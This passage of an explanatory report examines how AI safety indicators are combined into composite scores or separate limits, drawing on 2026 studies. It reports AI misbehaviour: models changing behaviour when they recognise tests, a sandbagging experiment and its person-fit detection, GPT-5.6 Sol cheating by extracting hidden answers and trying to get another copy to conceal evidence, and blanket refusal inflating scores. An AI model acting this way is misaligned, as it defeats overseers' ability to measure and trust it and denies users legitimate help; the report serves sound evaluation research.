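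The geometric mean blocks compensation completely only when a safety value is exactly zero. Designers often prevent this by replacing zeros with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, uses one billionth. The choice of number can change the result a lot. Fourati applied the different means to published ability scores for GPT-5, a 2025 model that scored 0 on storing long-term memories. With the zero replaced by one millionth, the arithmetic mean was 58 out of 100, the geometric mean 16 and the harmonic mean 0. Using one hundredth instead would have raised the geometric mean to about 40.

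The strictest means also have drawbacks. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made videos, rejects the minimum because it ignores every improvement outside the worst dimension. *A Reference-Free Score* warns that a single faulty measurement can determine the minimum. Separate limits have the same problem, since one badly calibrated detector can block everything.

For some sets of models, the choice hardly matters. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of their scores in three categories. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. One would expect this if models that do well in one category mostly do well in the others. The result is less reassuring for safety, where the most concerning model may be one with a single very bad reading. *The Token Efficiency Index* suggests comparing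 the arithmetic and geometric rankings, because a large difference shows that good results are compensating for a weak one. An evaluator could use this as a quick check before trusting an average.

### Relative scaling and double counting

A strict mean can't correct problems in the numbers that go into it. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then inside published jailbreak prompts. He combined four measures with a geometric mean:

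- the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded
- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the increase in successful requests when he added the jailbreak prompts
- the difference in success between cybercrime requests and requests related to weapons of mass destruction.

Pal rescaled each measure so that the best of the twelve models got 100 and the worst got 0. He presents the composite as a description of those models and warns against treating it as a calibrated measure, but it still shows clearly what can go wrong.

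Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 because it was the best of the twelve models on every measure, even though 9.4% of the jailbreak attempts against it succeeded. The scores also change when the evaluator tests different models. Mixtral-8x7B, with a jailbreak success rate of 41%, got about 58. If Pal had left out the six smallest models, Mixtral would have had the highest success rate of those remaining, so its score on that measure, and therefore its composite, would have been 0. In a group of excellent models with success rates from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model at 0.2% would also get 0. A developer can't set a meaningful release threshold on such a scale. Choosing fixed reference points before testing avoids the problem.

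The composite also counts jailbreak success twice. One indicator is the success rate with jailbreak prompts, and another is the increase over the rate for plain requests. Few plain requests succeeded, so the two indicators are nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.996 across the twelve models. Jailbreak success therefore has about half the total weight, although it appears to have a quarter. Removing the duplicate would change the scores modestly, raising Mixtral from about 58 to 62 and Phi-3.5-mini from 78 to 79. Separate limits are much less sensitive to duplicates, because two nearly identical indicators usually exceed equivalent limits together.

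The duplicate also lets a model improve its score by behaving worse. Phi-3.5-mini complied with 4.8% of plain harmful requests and 25.4% of those with jailbreak prompts, an increase of 20.6 points. If it had complied with 15% of the plain requests and everything else had stayed the same, the increase would have been 10.4 points and its composite would have risen from 78 to about 83. A monotonicity constraint on the four measures wouldn't prevent this, because one of them is defined as that increase, which shrinks when a model complies with more plain requests.

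Combining similar indicators first can limit double counting. The JRC slides cite the European Skills Index, which uses an arithmetic mean within each group of indicators and a geometric mean across groups. If Pal's composite averaged the two jailbreak measures first, together they would have a third of the weight instead of half. The evaluator still has to decide which indicators belong together, and a correlation across twelve past models is weak evidence that two indicators will agree on the next model.

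## Do AI safety indicators measure one thing?

Without labelled failures, an evaluator can learn weights for a composite score only from how the indicators vary together across models. This works if the indicators share one latent factor and that factor is danger. Several 2026 studies looked for a single factor in current safety tests, and none found one that fits well.

### What a score can learn without labels

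With labelled cases, an evaluator can estimate how much each indicator rises in unsafe models. Without labels, the evaluator has to rely on correlations between the indicators and assume that they are correlated because they all reflect danger.

The five-indicator example shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose 10% of models have the spread failure, which raises each of five otherwise independent indicators by 1. Across all models, each pair of indicators then has a correlation of only 0.08. With unlimited data, a one-factor model would correctly give all five the same loading. But with 134 models, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.09.

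A harmless similarity between two indicators can easily outweigh this signal. If two of the five indicators correlate at 0.6 because they use similar questions, those two have loadings of about 0.8 on the factor, and the other three have loadings of about 0.1. The score then mostly measures how models respond to that type of question.

The factor's direction is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of all the loadings and of every model's position on the factor leaves the fit unchanged, so someone has to decide which end is dangerous. They can do this only if the indicators with large loadings all get worse towards the same end.

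### Factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis tests whether a few unobserved traits can account for the correlations among many indicators. In the one-factor model introduced earlier, *x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*θ* + *e*ᵢ, the correlation between two standardised indicators must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Eight indicators have 28 correlations, which the model must reproduce with only eight loadings, so it can fail to fit the data. For example, no one-factor model fits if the first two indicators correlate strongly, the next two correlate strongly, and the two pairs are unrelated.

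Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with individual questions, called items. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ)).

Here *θ*ₘ is the model's ability, which on a safety test might be its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, *b*ⱼ, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, *a*ⱼ, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less reliably.

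Once the item parameters are known, a model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of *a*ⱼ over the items it passed. Item response theory therefore produces a weighted score whose weights come from the data, without anyone labelling models safe or unsafe. The fitted probabilities can also be used to spot models that deliberately underperform on selected questions.

Learned item weights can be as unstable as other learned weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted its formula to half of its models, picked the 25 most discriminating items in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and then refitted the formula to the other half. The items kept only 28% of their original discrimination on average. With a penalty on extreme values, they kept 68%.

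### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The same researchers, two of them from the UK AI Security Institute, carried out the largest of these studies, dated August 2026. They collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. Only 169 models had complete responses on all eight, and the automated judges failed on at least one item for 35 of those. That left 134 models for studying the latent structure. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the estimates.

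One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and observed correlations, was 0.32, when a good fit is usually below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. Adding factors always explains more variance, so the researchers also used the comparative fit index, which measures the improvement over a model with no correlations. The index was 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

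| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | 1 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, surprisingly shares a factor with a test of common misconceptions. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer.

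The exact number of factors is uncertain. RMSEA never reached the level of a close fit, and a stricter version of one test kept only two factors. When the researchers fitted a model to all the items at once, one criterion also favoured two. They treat the finding of at least two factors as the firm result and call the factor names summaries that nobody has yet validated.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

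A higher score is better on all eight benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are −0.77 and −0.67. Apparently, some models refuse anything suspicious more readily than others, which raises their scores on the first two benchmarks and lowers their scores on the third.

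This is why the average correlation among the three is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that all three reward refusal raises the average to (0.89 + 0.77 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.78. The researchers then estimated the composite's ranking of models from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation between the estimated and full rankings was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. For the composite of all eight benchmarks, 25 random items gave 0.65 before and 0.82 after, a larger gain than any tested method for choosing better items achieved.

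Reversing an indicator with a negative loading makes the sum a better measure of the factor, because that loading no longer cancels part of the others. Suppose three standardised indicators have loadings of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 on one factor. The loadings add up to 1.0, and the factor accounts for 57% of the variance of the indicators' sum. With the third indicator reversed, the loadings add up to 2.6 and the factor accounts for 90%.

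But the reversed composite is a poor measure of safety. It measures strictness well, so it would give its best score to a model that refuses every request. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has to keep each indicator's original direction, even though their sum then doesn't measure a single trait.

Scoring every indicator so that a higher value is more worrying would still leave harmful compliance and over-refusal negatively correlated. A score learned without labels would give them weights of opposite signs, so a model would score better either for refusing harmless requests or for complying with harmful ones. Ruling that out requires knowing what the developer wants.

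### Copyright questions in HarmBench

Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests explains results on HarmBench. It uses published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford University. Models passed 67% of the items on HarmBench. Three other HELM datasets seemed to test the same tendency, but models passed 92% to 94% of their items, leaving too little variation to study.

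HarmBench has three types of item. The researchers used 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the results and tested how well different statistical models could predict them. The best one-trait model typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%. A model with a separate trait for each type of item gave it about 77%, and predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

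The copyright trait differed most from the others. Direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright items correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass without being inclined to refuse anything. Their explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure memorisation.

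Removing the copyright items made the difference smaller. In all five splits, separate traits for direct and contextual requests still predicted hidden results better than one trait did, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. For many purposes, an evaluator could probably treat those two types as one indicator and report copyright separately.

The single score also made some comparisons between companies misleading. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which they differed. When they matched models separately for each type of item, only one such item remained. They caution that the second method can also hide real differences. They had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

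### Benchmarks for agents

Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, agree even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a log of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The table shows the model with the best result on each benchmark, and one that did badly on AgentHarm. Higher scores are safer in every column.

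| Model | R-Judge, harmless logs recognised | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. A developer using one score in place of the other could therefore choose a very different model.

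A standard test for the number of factors found none. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether a general safety factor exists, because 18 models are too few to show it either way. In their early results, from seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. An evaluator who fits a latent factor to a few past models could easily base a score on a correlation that would disappear with more models.

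### An auditing rubric with 38 dimensions

Automated audits produce many ratings from the same conversation, so those ratings may share a common factor. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model probes another and a judge rates the conversation on 38 dimensions. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used Petri in May 2026 to audit small and medium-sized Qwen3.5 models, both with and without their refusal behaviour.

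Most dimensions were of little use for comparing these models. Thirteen never registered anything, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations, and three hardly differed between the models. The researchers ran a principal component analysis on the remaining 14. This method finds the weighted sum that captures the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The first component explained 52.7% of the variance, whereas it would have explained about 7% if the dimensions had been uncorrelated. It took four components to explain 80%.

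Among these studies, this is the best evidence for a common factor, but the design made finding one more likely. The researchers deliberately included models with and without refusal training, which would move many ratings together. Several dimensions, such as "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention", also mean nearly the same thing. Ratings of models that differ in less obvious ways might have a much weaker first component.

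### Correlation with general capability

A factor shared by safety indicators may be general capability. More capable models understand questions better, which can improve their results on a safety test without making them less likely to cause harm. Researchers have used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress.

Of the 14 active dimensions in the Petri results, four differed only between models with and without refusal training, four only between small and larger models, and six in both comparisons. The rating for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended strongly on which model the researchers tested, but at two of the three model sizes it separated models with refusal training from those without it about as well as guessing, or worse. Gautam and colleagues conclude that this rating was tracking capability.

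Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and found that the correlation depends on which safety result one looks at:

- Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe logs, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of harmless logs that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.
- Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −0.44 with the two knowledge tests combined, so more knowledgeable models behaved worse. In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16.
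- Resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.08 in the original group of 21 models and 0.34 in a group of 41.

The changes between the smaller and larger groups could be due to chance, but there is little sign of one stable relationship that an evaluator could subtract from every indicator.

A score learned without labels could even reward knowledge and penalise safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on their three agent benchmarks and two knowledge tests. On the first component, both knowledge tests had the same sign as R-Judge and InjecAgent, while AgentHarm had the opposite sign. If that component were used as a safety score, a model would look slightly less safe for not completing harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues present the analysis only as a description of these models, and AgentHarm's sign changed when they left out Meta's models.

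AgentHarm may also give weak models better scores, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. This could be part of the reason Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first. Its score is some evidence about present risk, since an agent that can't complete a harmful task does less damage, but it is little evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

Evaluators can control for capability by comparing only the parts of two indicators that the knowledge tests don't predict. This makes sense when they want to know whether safety training worked, but it would be a mistake for a dangerous-capability test, because the danger there comes from the capability itself.

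### How reliable a composite is

Even if indicators measure several things, their average might still rank models consistently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined this by testing six models, directly and in three scaffolds, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A scaffold is software around a model that, for example, splits a task into parts or has several copies of the model discuss it.

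The reliability statistic is the generalisability coefficient,

G = *σ*²(models) / [*σ*²(models) + *σ*²(error)].

The first variance measures how much models differ in their average score over all the benchmarks and set-ups an evaluator might have used. The error variance comes from using only these four benchmarks and four set-ups. A coefficient of 1 means that another selection of benchmarks and set-ups would rank the models the same way, and 0 means that the composite's ranking does not help predict how another selection would rank them.

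Gringras obtained a coefficient of 0.251 from the five models with complete results. The models' true scores had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a standard error of about 4.5 points in each model's composite score. If the true scores and errors are normally distributed, the composite ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about two times in three. The largest source of random variation was that different models did relatively well on different benchmarks, as one would expect if the benchmarks measure different traits.

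The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 (guessing) to 0.879 (ordering about nine pairs in ten correctly). Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58. Using the data from before some cases were excluded lowered it to 0.00, and a method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37. Gringras concludes that the interval is too wide to support using one composite for a release decision, but that the data don't prove the composite useless. More models would narrow the interval, and more benchmarks would make the composite more reliable. With twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups, the projected coefficient is 0.51.

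The coefficient treats the four benchmarks as a sample from many possible ones. A developer who cares about only these four behaviours doesn't need the ranking to carry over to other behaviours, so for that developer the composite's reliability would be above 0.251.

### Predicting a defined harm

If a study finds several factors behind AI safety indicators, a composite of them can't be read as a measure of one trait called safety, but it could still be used to predict a particular harm. The vital signs in the hospital score NEWS don't need to measure the same thing, because researchers can check whether the total predicts death or admission to intensive care. A learned score for AI could likewise combine refusal, truthfulness and resistance to prompt injection if each helped to predict the harm in question.

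The strong correlations that a factor model needs can even make such a score worse, because correlated indicators repeat much of the same information, as in the earlier example of a spread failure.

Some evidence suggests that an indicator can predict a narrow outcome without a general safety factor. After adjusting for the knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is far from showing that AgentHarm predicts real damage. R-Judge and InjecAgent had no clear relationship with the jailbreak test.

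Like any learned score, a score fitted to a defined harm needs cases with known outcomes. Developers deciding whether to release a model have almost no such cases for the worst harms, so if the indicators lack a common factor, they can't justify combining them by showing that the combined score predicts those harms.

Developers can still choose the weights by hand, which requires neither labels nor a common factor. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite of different behaviours can rank overall safety, and that such a ranking is enough for some purposes. But developers cannot determine from correlations which trade-offs between those behaviours to accept.

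## Which dangerous behaviours can a composite score hide?

In a weighted average, good results in some areas can offset bad behaviour in another, so a model that behaves badly in one area can still get a reassuring total. The total can also hide behaviour that is rare or that stops during tests, and a scoring rule can remove a behaviour before the averaging starts. These gaps matter more once developers use the score to choose or train models, because doing so favours whatever raises the score most easily.

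### One bad result among ten hazards

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on ten hazards, including self-harm, hate speech and illegal activities. An AI tool wrote 25 prompts for each hazard and judged every answer safe or unsafe. After Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had judged inconsistently, the average safety score was 73.2% overall but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, a hazard that covers revealing personal details and writing text falsely attributed to real people.

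The table shows the six models with the highest averages and two others. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Rank by average | Average over ten hazards | Lowest score on any hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 86.0% | 31.8% |
| Nova Premier | 3 | 85.6% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 85.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 5 | 85.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 83.1% | 31.8% |
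| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 78.5% | 40.9% |
| Grok 3 | 13 | 68.7% | 40.9% |

None of the top six models answered even half of the privacy and impersonation prompts safely. A company that chose Claude Haiku 3.5 based on its average score, and then used it to write messages in customers' names, would be using a model that failed most of the prompts most relevant to that task. Even if Haiku had failed all 22 prompts on this hazard, its average would only have dropped to about 82%, and it would still have ranked sixth of the 20 models.

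The average also depends heavily on which hazards the evaluator includes. Scores differed much more between hazards than between models, and Contreras found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the test had covered only misinformation, malicious use and hate speech, the overall average would have been 93%.

A separate limit of 50% on each hazard would have revealed the problem, but it would also have rejected all 20 models. Ranking the models by their lowest hazard score isn't reliable either. Grok 3 comes joint second, but it leads the models at 31.8% by only two answers out of 22.

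It is less clear how dangerous the hidden behaviour is. Contreras suggests that developers may see imitating public figures as creative or satirical and allow it on purpose. His company, Aymara, makes the tool that judged the answers. One person checked a sample of 226 answers and agreed with the tool on 93%.

### Rare and conditional failures

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of test scenarios can change an average by at most one percentage point, however harmful it is. A correction to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how little a rare behaviour affects a total. Agents running the model together had scored 86.81% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved check then flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the total fell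 only to 86.57%.

Losing three correct answers lowered the total by 0.24 points, so the test has about 1,250 questions and the agents took these shortcuts on fewer than 1% of them. A reader who saw only the two totals could not tell that the agents had taken any shortcuts. However, BrowseComp measures capability, and finding a leaked answer may do no harm.

Averaging over repeated attempts can also hide how failures are distributed. Suppose model A fails 5% of attempts on every prompt, while model B fails every attempt on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 5%. An attacker who can try each prompt ten times will get a harmful answer from A on about 40% of prompts and from B on only 5%, though on those prompts B fails on the first try.

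Averaging attempts is still useful. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends that researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing average scores over several attempts to reduce random variation between runs. An evaluator can do this and also publish the share of prompts with at least one failure.

Some failures appear only late in a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes general guidance on safety evaluations that Anthropic published in November 2026. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated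 conversation.

If a model answers nine questions safely in every conversation and the tenth unsafely, 90% of its answers are safe, but it fails every conversation under a rule that allows no unsafe answers. That rule also increases false alarms, as separate limits do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would wrongly fail about 10% of ten-answer conversations, if its errors are independent.

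A rare failure may not occur during the test, in which case neither a composite score nor a separate limit can detect it. Anthropic's wellbeing advice suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests. A model that passes all 100 could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Pass rates also hide severity. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it examined reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates. Two models can each fail 1% of a test, one by giving mildly bad advice and the other by giving usable instructions for a weapon. Anthropic's wellbeing advice is to include cases of different severity and report results for each level, which would reveal this difference.

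### Good behaviour only during tests

Even an accurate average of test results is misleading if the model behaves differently outside the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

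*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports an experiment that imitates this. The researchers gave models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, with an instruction that described the session as a test and asked for maximum caution. In one version, the models had to be cautious on every request. Of the two selective versions, one required caution only in the harm category where the models were weakest, and the other only when a trigger phrase appeared.

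The selective versions raised the estimated ability to refuse harmful requests by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, the unit of the ability scale. For a request with a discrimination of 1 that the model would otherwise refuse half the time, this raises the chance of refusal to 56–59%. An evaluator who saw only the ability estimate could easily take the change for a slight improvement, but a model that hides its weakest category this way could still help users with requests in that category after release.

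The researchers detected most of these runs with a person-fit test, which checks whether a model's pattern of passes and failures makes sense for its ability. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones gets a low result, even if its total is ordinary. The statistic they used, *l*_z, starts with the log probability of the model's answers:

*l* = Σ [*x*ⱼ log *P*ⱼ + (1 − *x*ⱼ) log(1 − *P*ⱼ)].

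Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if the model passes item *j* and 0 if it fails, and *P*ⱼ is the probability of a pass at the model's estimated ability. Subtracting the expected value of *l* and dividing by its standard deviation gives *l*_z.

Suppose a test has ten equally discriminating items: five easy ones, which a model of average ability passes 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it passes 10% of the time. The three models in the table each pass five items, so they have the same total and the same estimated ability.

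| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Log probability of the answers | *l*_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −5.4 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −9.8 | −3.2 |

The third pattern is very unlikely for a model that behaves the same way in every category. A model that is cautious in only one category can produce it by refusing hard requests there while complying with easier ones elsewhere.

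The researchers set the threshold at an *l*_z of −0.87, which flagged the lowest 10% of 171 models run without the special instruction. The test flagged between 80% and 100% of the selective runs, depending on which of three wordings of the instruction the researchers used.

It worked much worse when models were cautious on every request. With two of the wordings it flagged only 18% to 20% of runs, not far above the false-alarm rate, and with the third it flagged 70%. A model that refuses more requests of every kind produces much the same pattern as one that is always strict, so there is often nothing unusual to detect.

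Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, which was enough for the researchers to detect 84% of the uniformly cautious runs by comparing a 40-item test result with the model's earlier ability. Using both tests together, they detected 94% to 97% of runs in every version. But a newly trained model has no earlier result, and an earlier result doesn't help if the model was already behaving unusually well when it was tested.

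These percentages come from only 10 or 11 runs for each wording and version, and the models were following a simple instruction. The researchers warn that a model trained to evade the tests could be harder to catch, for example because it might vary its answers more carefully.

### When scoring rules remove the behaviour

Before combining results, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. This choice mattered when METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

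| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

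The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Cheating can be a warning sign, and so can a long time horizon, because a model that completes longer tasks alone could do more damage. But METR's usual method gives a model a shorter time horizon if it cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. A developer who judged danger by time horizon alone would therefore find the model less worrying because it cheated. METR avoided this problem by describing the cheating separately.

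Other scoring rules can hide a dangerous part of an answer behind a good part. According to Kumari, Anthropic pointed out in its November guidance that a cautionary note can lead an AI judge to pass an answer that also contains dangerous details. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in factories. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and then recommend an action that breaks procedure or relies on a faulty measurement. A test that scores only the diagnosis would record a success, even though following the advice could cause an accident. ADMITBench scores the proposed action separately and gives no total score to an answer that fails any essential check. The white paper proposes this framework but doesn't report how well actual models do on it.

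### Choosing and training models by the score

The easiest way to improve many safety scores is to refuse more. Of the eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, five reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the five and 0% on the sixth, an average of 83% across those six. A model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would average 80%, so a developer who chose by this average would pick the first model, which is useless.

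The caution experiment shows that this can take little effort. Telling models to be cautious everywhere raised ability enough to increase the chance of refusing a typical borderline request from 50% to 84%, without retraining. The researchers didn't measure whether the same instruction made models refuse harmless requests. They also didn't select or train models on a composite score, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what such selection would do.

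More refusals can also cause harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic's November guidance gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. Such a model could do well on a refusal test while failing to support someone in a crisis or direct them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it rejects harmless ones. Measuring both isn't enough if the evaluator then averages them with weights that still reward blanket refusal.

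Selecting models by their score exaggerates their safety even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest (least worrying) score. Each score is the sum of a real difference in danger, with a standard deviation of 1, and a superficial difference, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the developer can expect the released version to score about 4.2 points below the average, but only 0.8 points of this will be a real reduction in danger. If the score had measured only real differences, the expected reduction would have been 1.9 points.

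Training on a composite score makes it more likely to hide a dangerous behaviour, because the developer can change the model until the score improves. Suppose the score is the sum of harmful compliance, over-refusal and deception, and a lower total is better. A month spent training the model to refuse more broadly lowers harmful compliance by 0.3 and raises over-refusal by 0.2, so the total improves by 0.1. A month of work on deception lowers deception by only 0.05. A developer who wants the fastest improvement will work on refusal and leave deception as it is. This would be reasonable if the weights matched the harm each behaviour causes, but they are rarely based on measurements of harm.

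Training can also teach a model to conceal a behaviour, which may be why METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents and shared them with METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

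Rejecting models with bad scores can reduce the danger more than retraining them, even if the test results look equally good afterwards. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 misbehave openly, 2 misbehave secretly and 88 behave well. Rejecting the 10 leaves 90 models, of which about 2% misbehave, compared with 12% before. If the developer instead retrains the 10, and the training corrects 6 but teaches 4 to hide their misbehaviour, no model misbehaves openly but 6% misbehave secretly.

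### Separate limits can fail too

A developer can also train a model to pass separate limits, and training to pass either rule encourages the kind of failure that the rule is worst at detecting. In the earlier five-indicator example, each limit is 2.32 if the five limits together flag 5% of safe models. A developer who works on each indicator only until it passes could end up with 2.3 on all five, a total of 11.5, which is more than three times the composite threshold of 3.68. A developer who works only on the total could instead bring four indicators to 0 and leave the fifth at 3.6, which is well above its separate limit.

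Limits do stop some easy ways to improve a score. A model that refuses everything would breach a limit on over-refusal, however well it did on the other indicators. But the developer has to think to measure over-refusal and set that limit. A developer can also train a model on the harmless requests used in the test, so that it answers those and still refuses similar ones. Contreras kept most of his prompts private to prevent this.

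Most of the other ways a behaviour can be hidden affect separate limits as much as composite scores. Contreras's result for privacy and impersonation is an average of 22 prompts, so it could hide that a model impersonates anyone on request if the model handles personal details well. GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed a 40-hour limit on time horizon under two of METR's three methods but meet it under METR's usual one. A model that is cautious on every test item will pass limits on harmful compliance as easily as it will improve its composite score.

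Neither a composite score nor separate limits can catch behaviour that nobody measures, as with the faults that set off none of Zabolotnii's detectors. A developer can also stop measuring some behaviours. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. It had good reason to, but a limit on a test's result has no effect while the test isn't being run.

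## How are indicators combined in practice, and can a score and separate limits work together?

AI developers mostly judge each hazard against its own threshold and rely on human judgement to weigh the evidence. Organisations that test other companies' models sometimes publish a total, and at least one warns users not to rely on it. An evaluator can also use a sum and separate limits together. In the five-indicator example, splitting the false-alarm allowance equally between them detects 37% of spread failures, compared with 46% for the sum alone. It detects 47% of concentrated failures, compared with 55% for the limits alone.

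### Thresholds for each hazard

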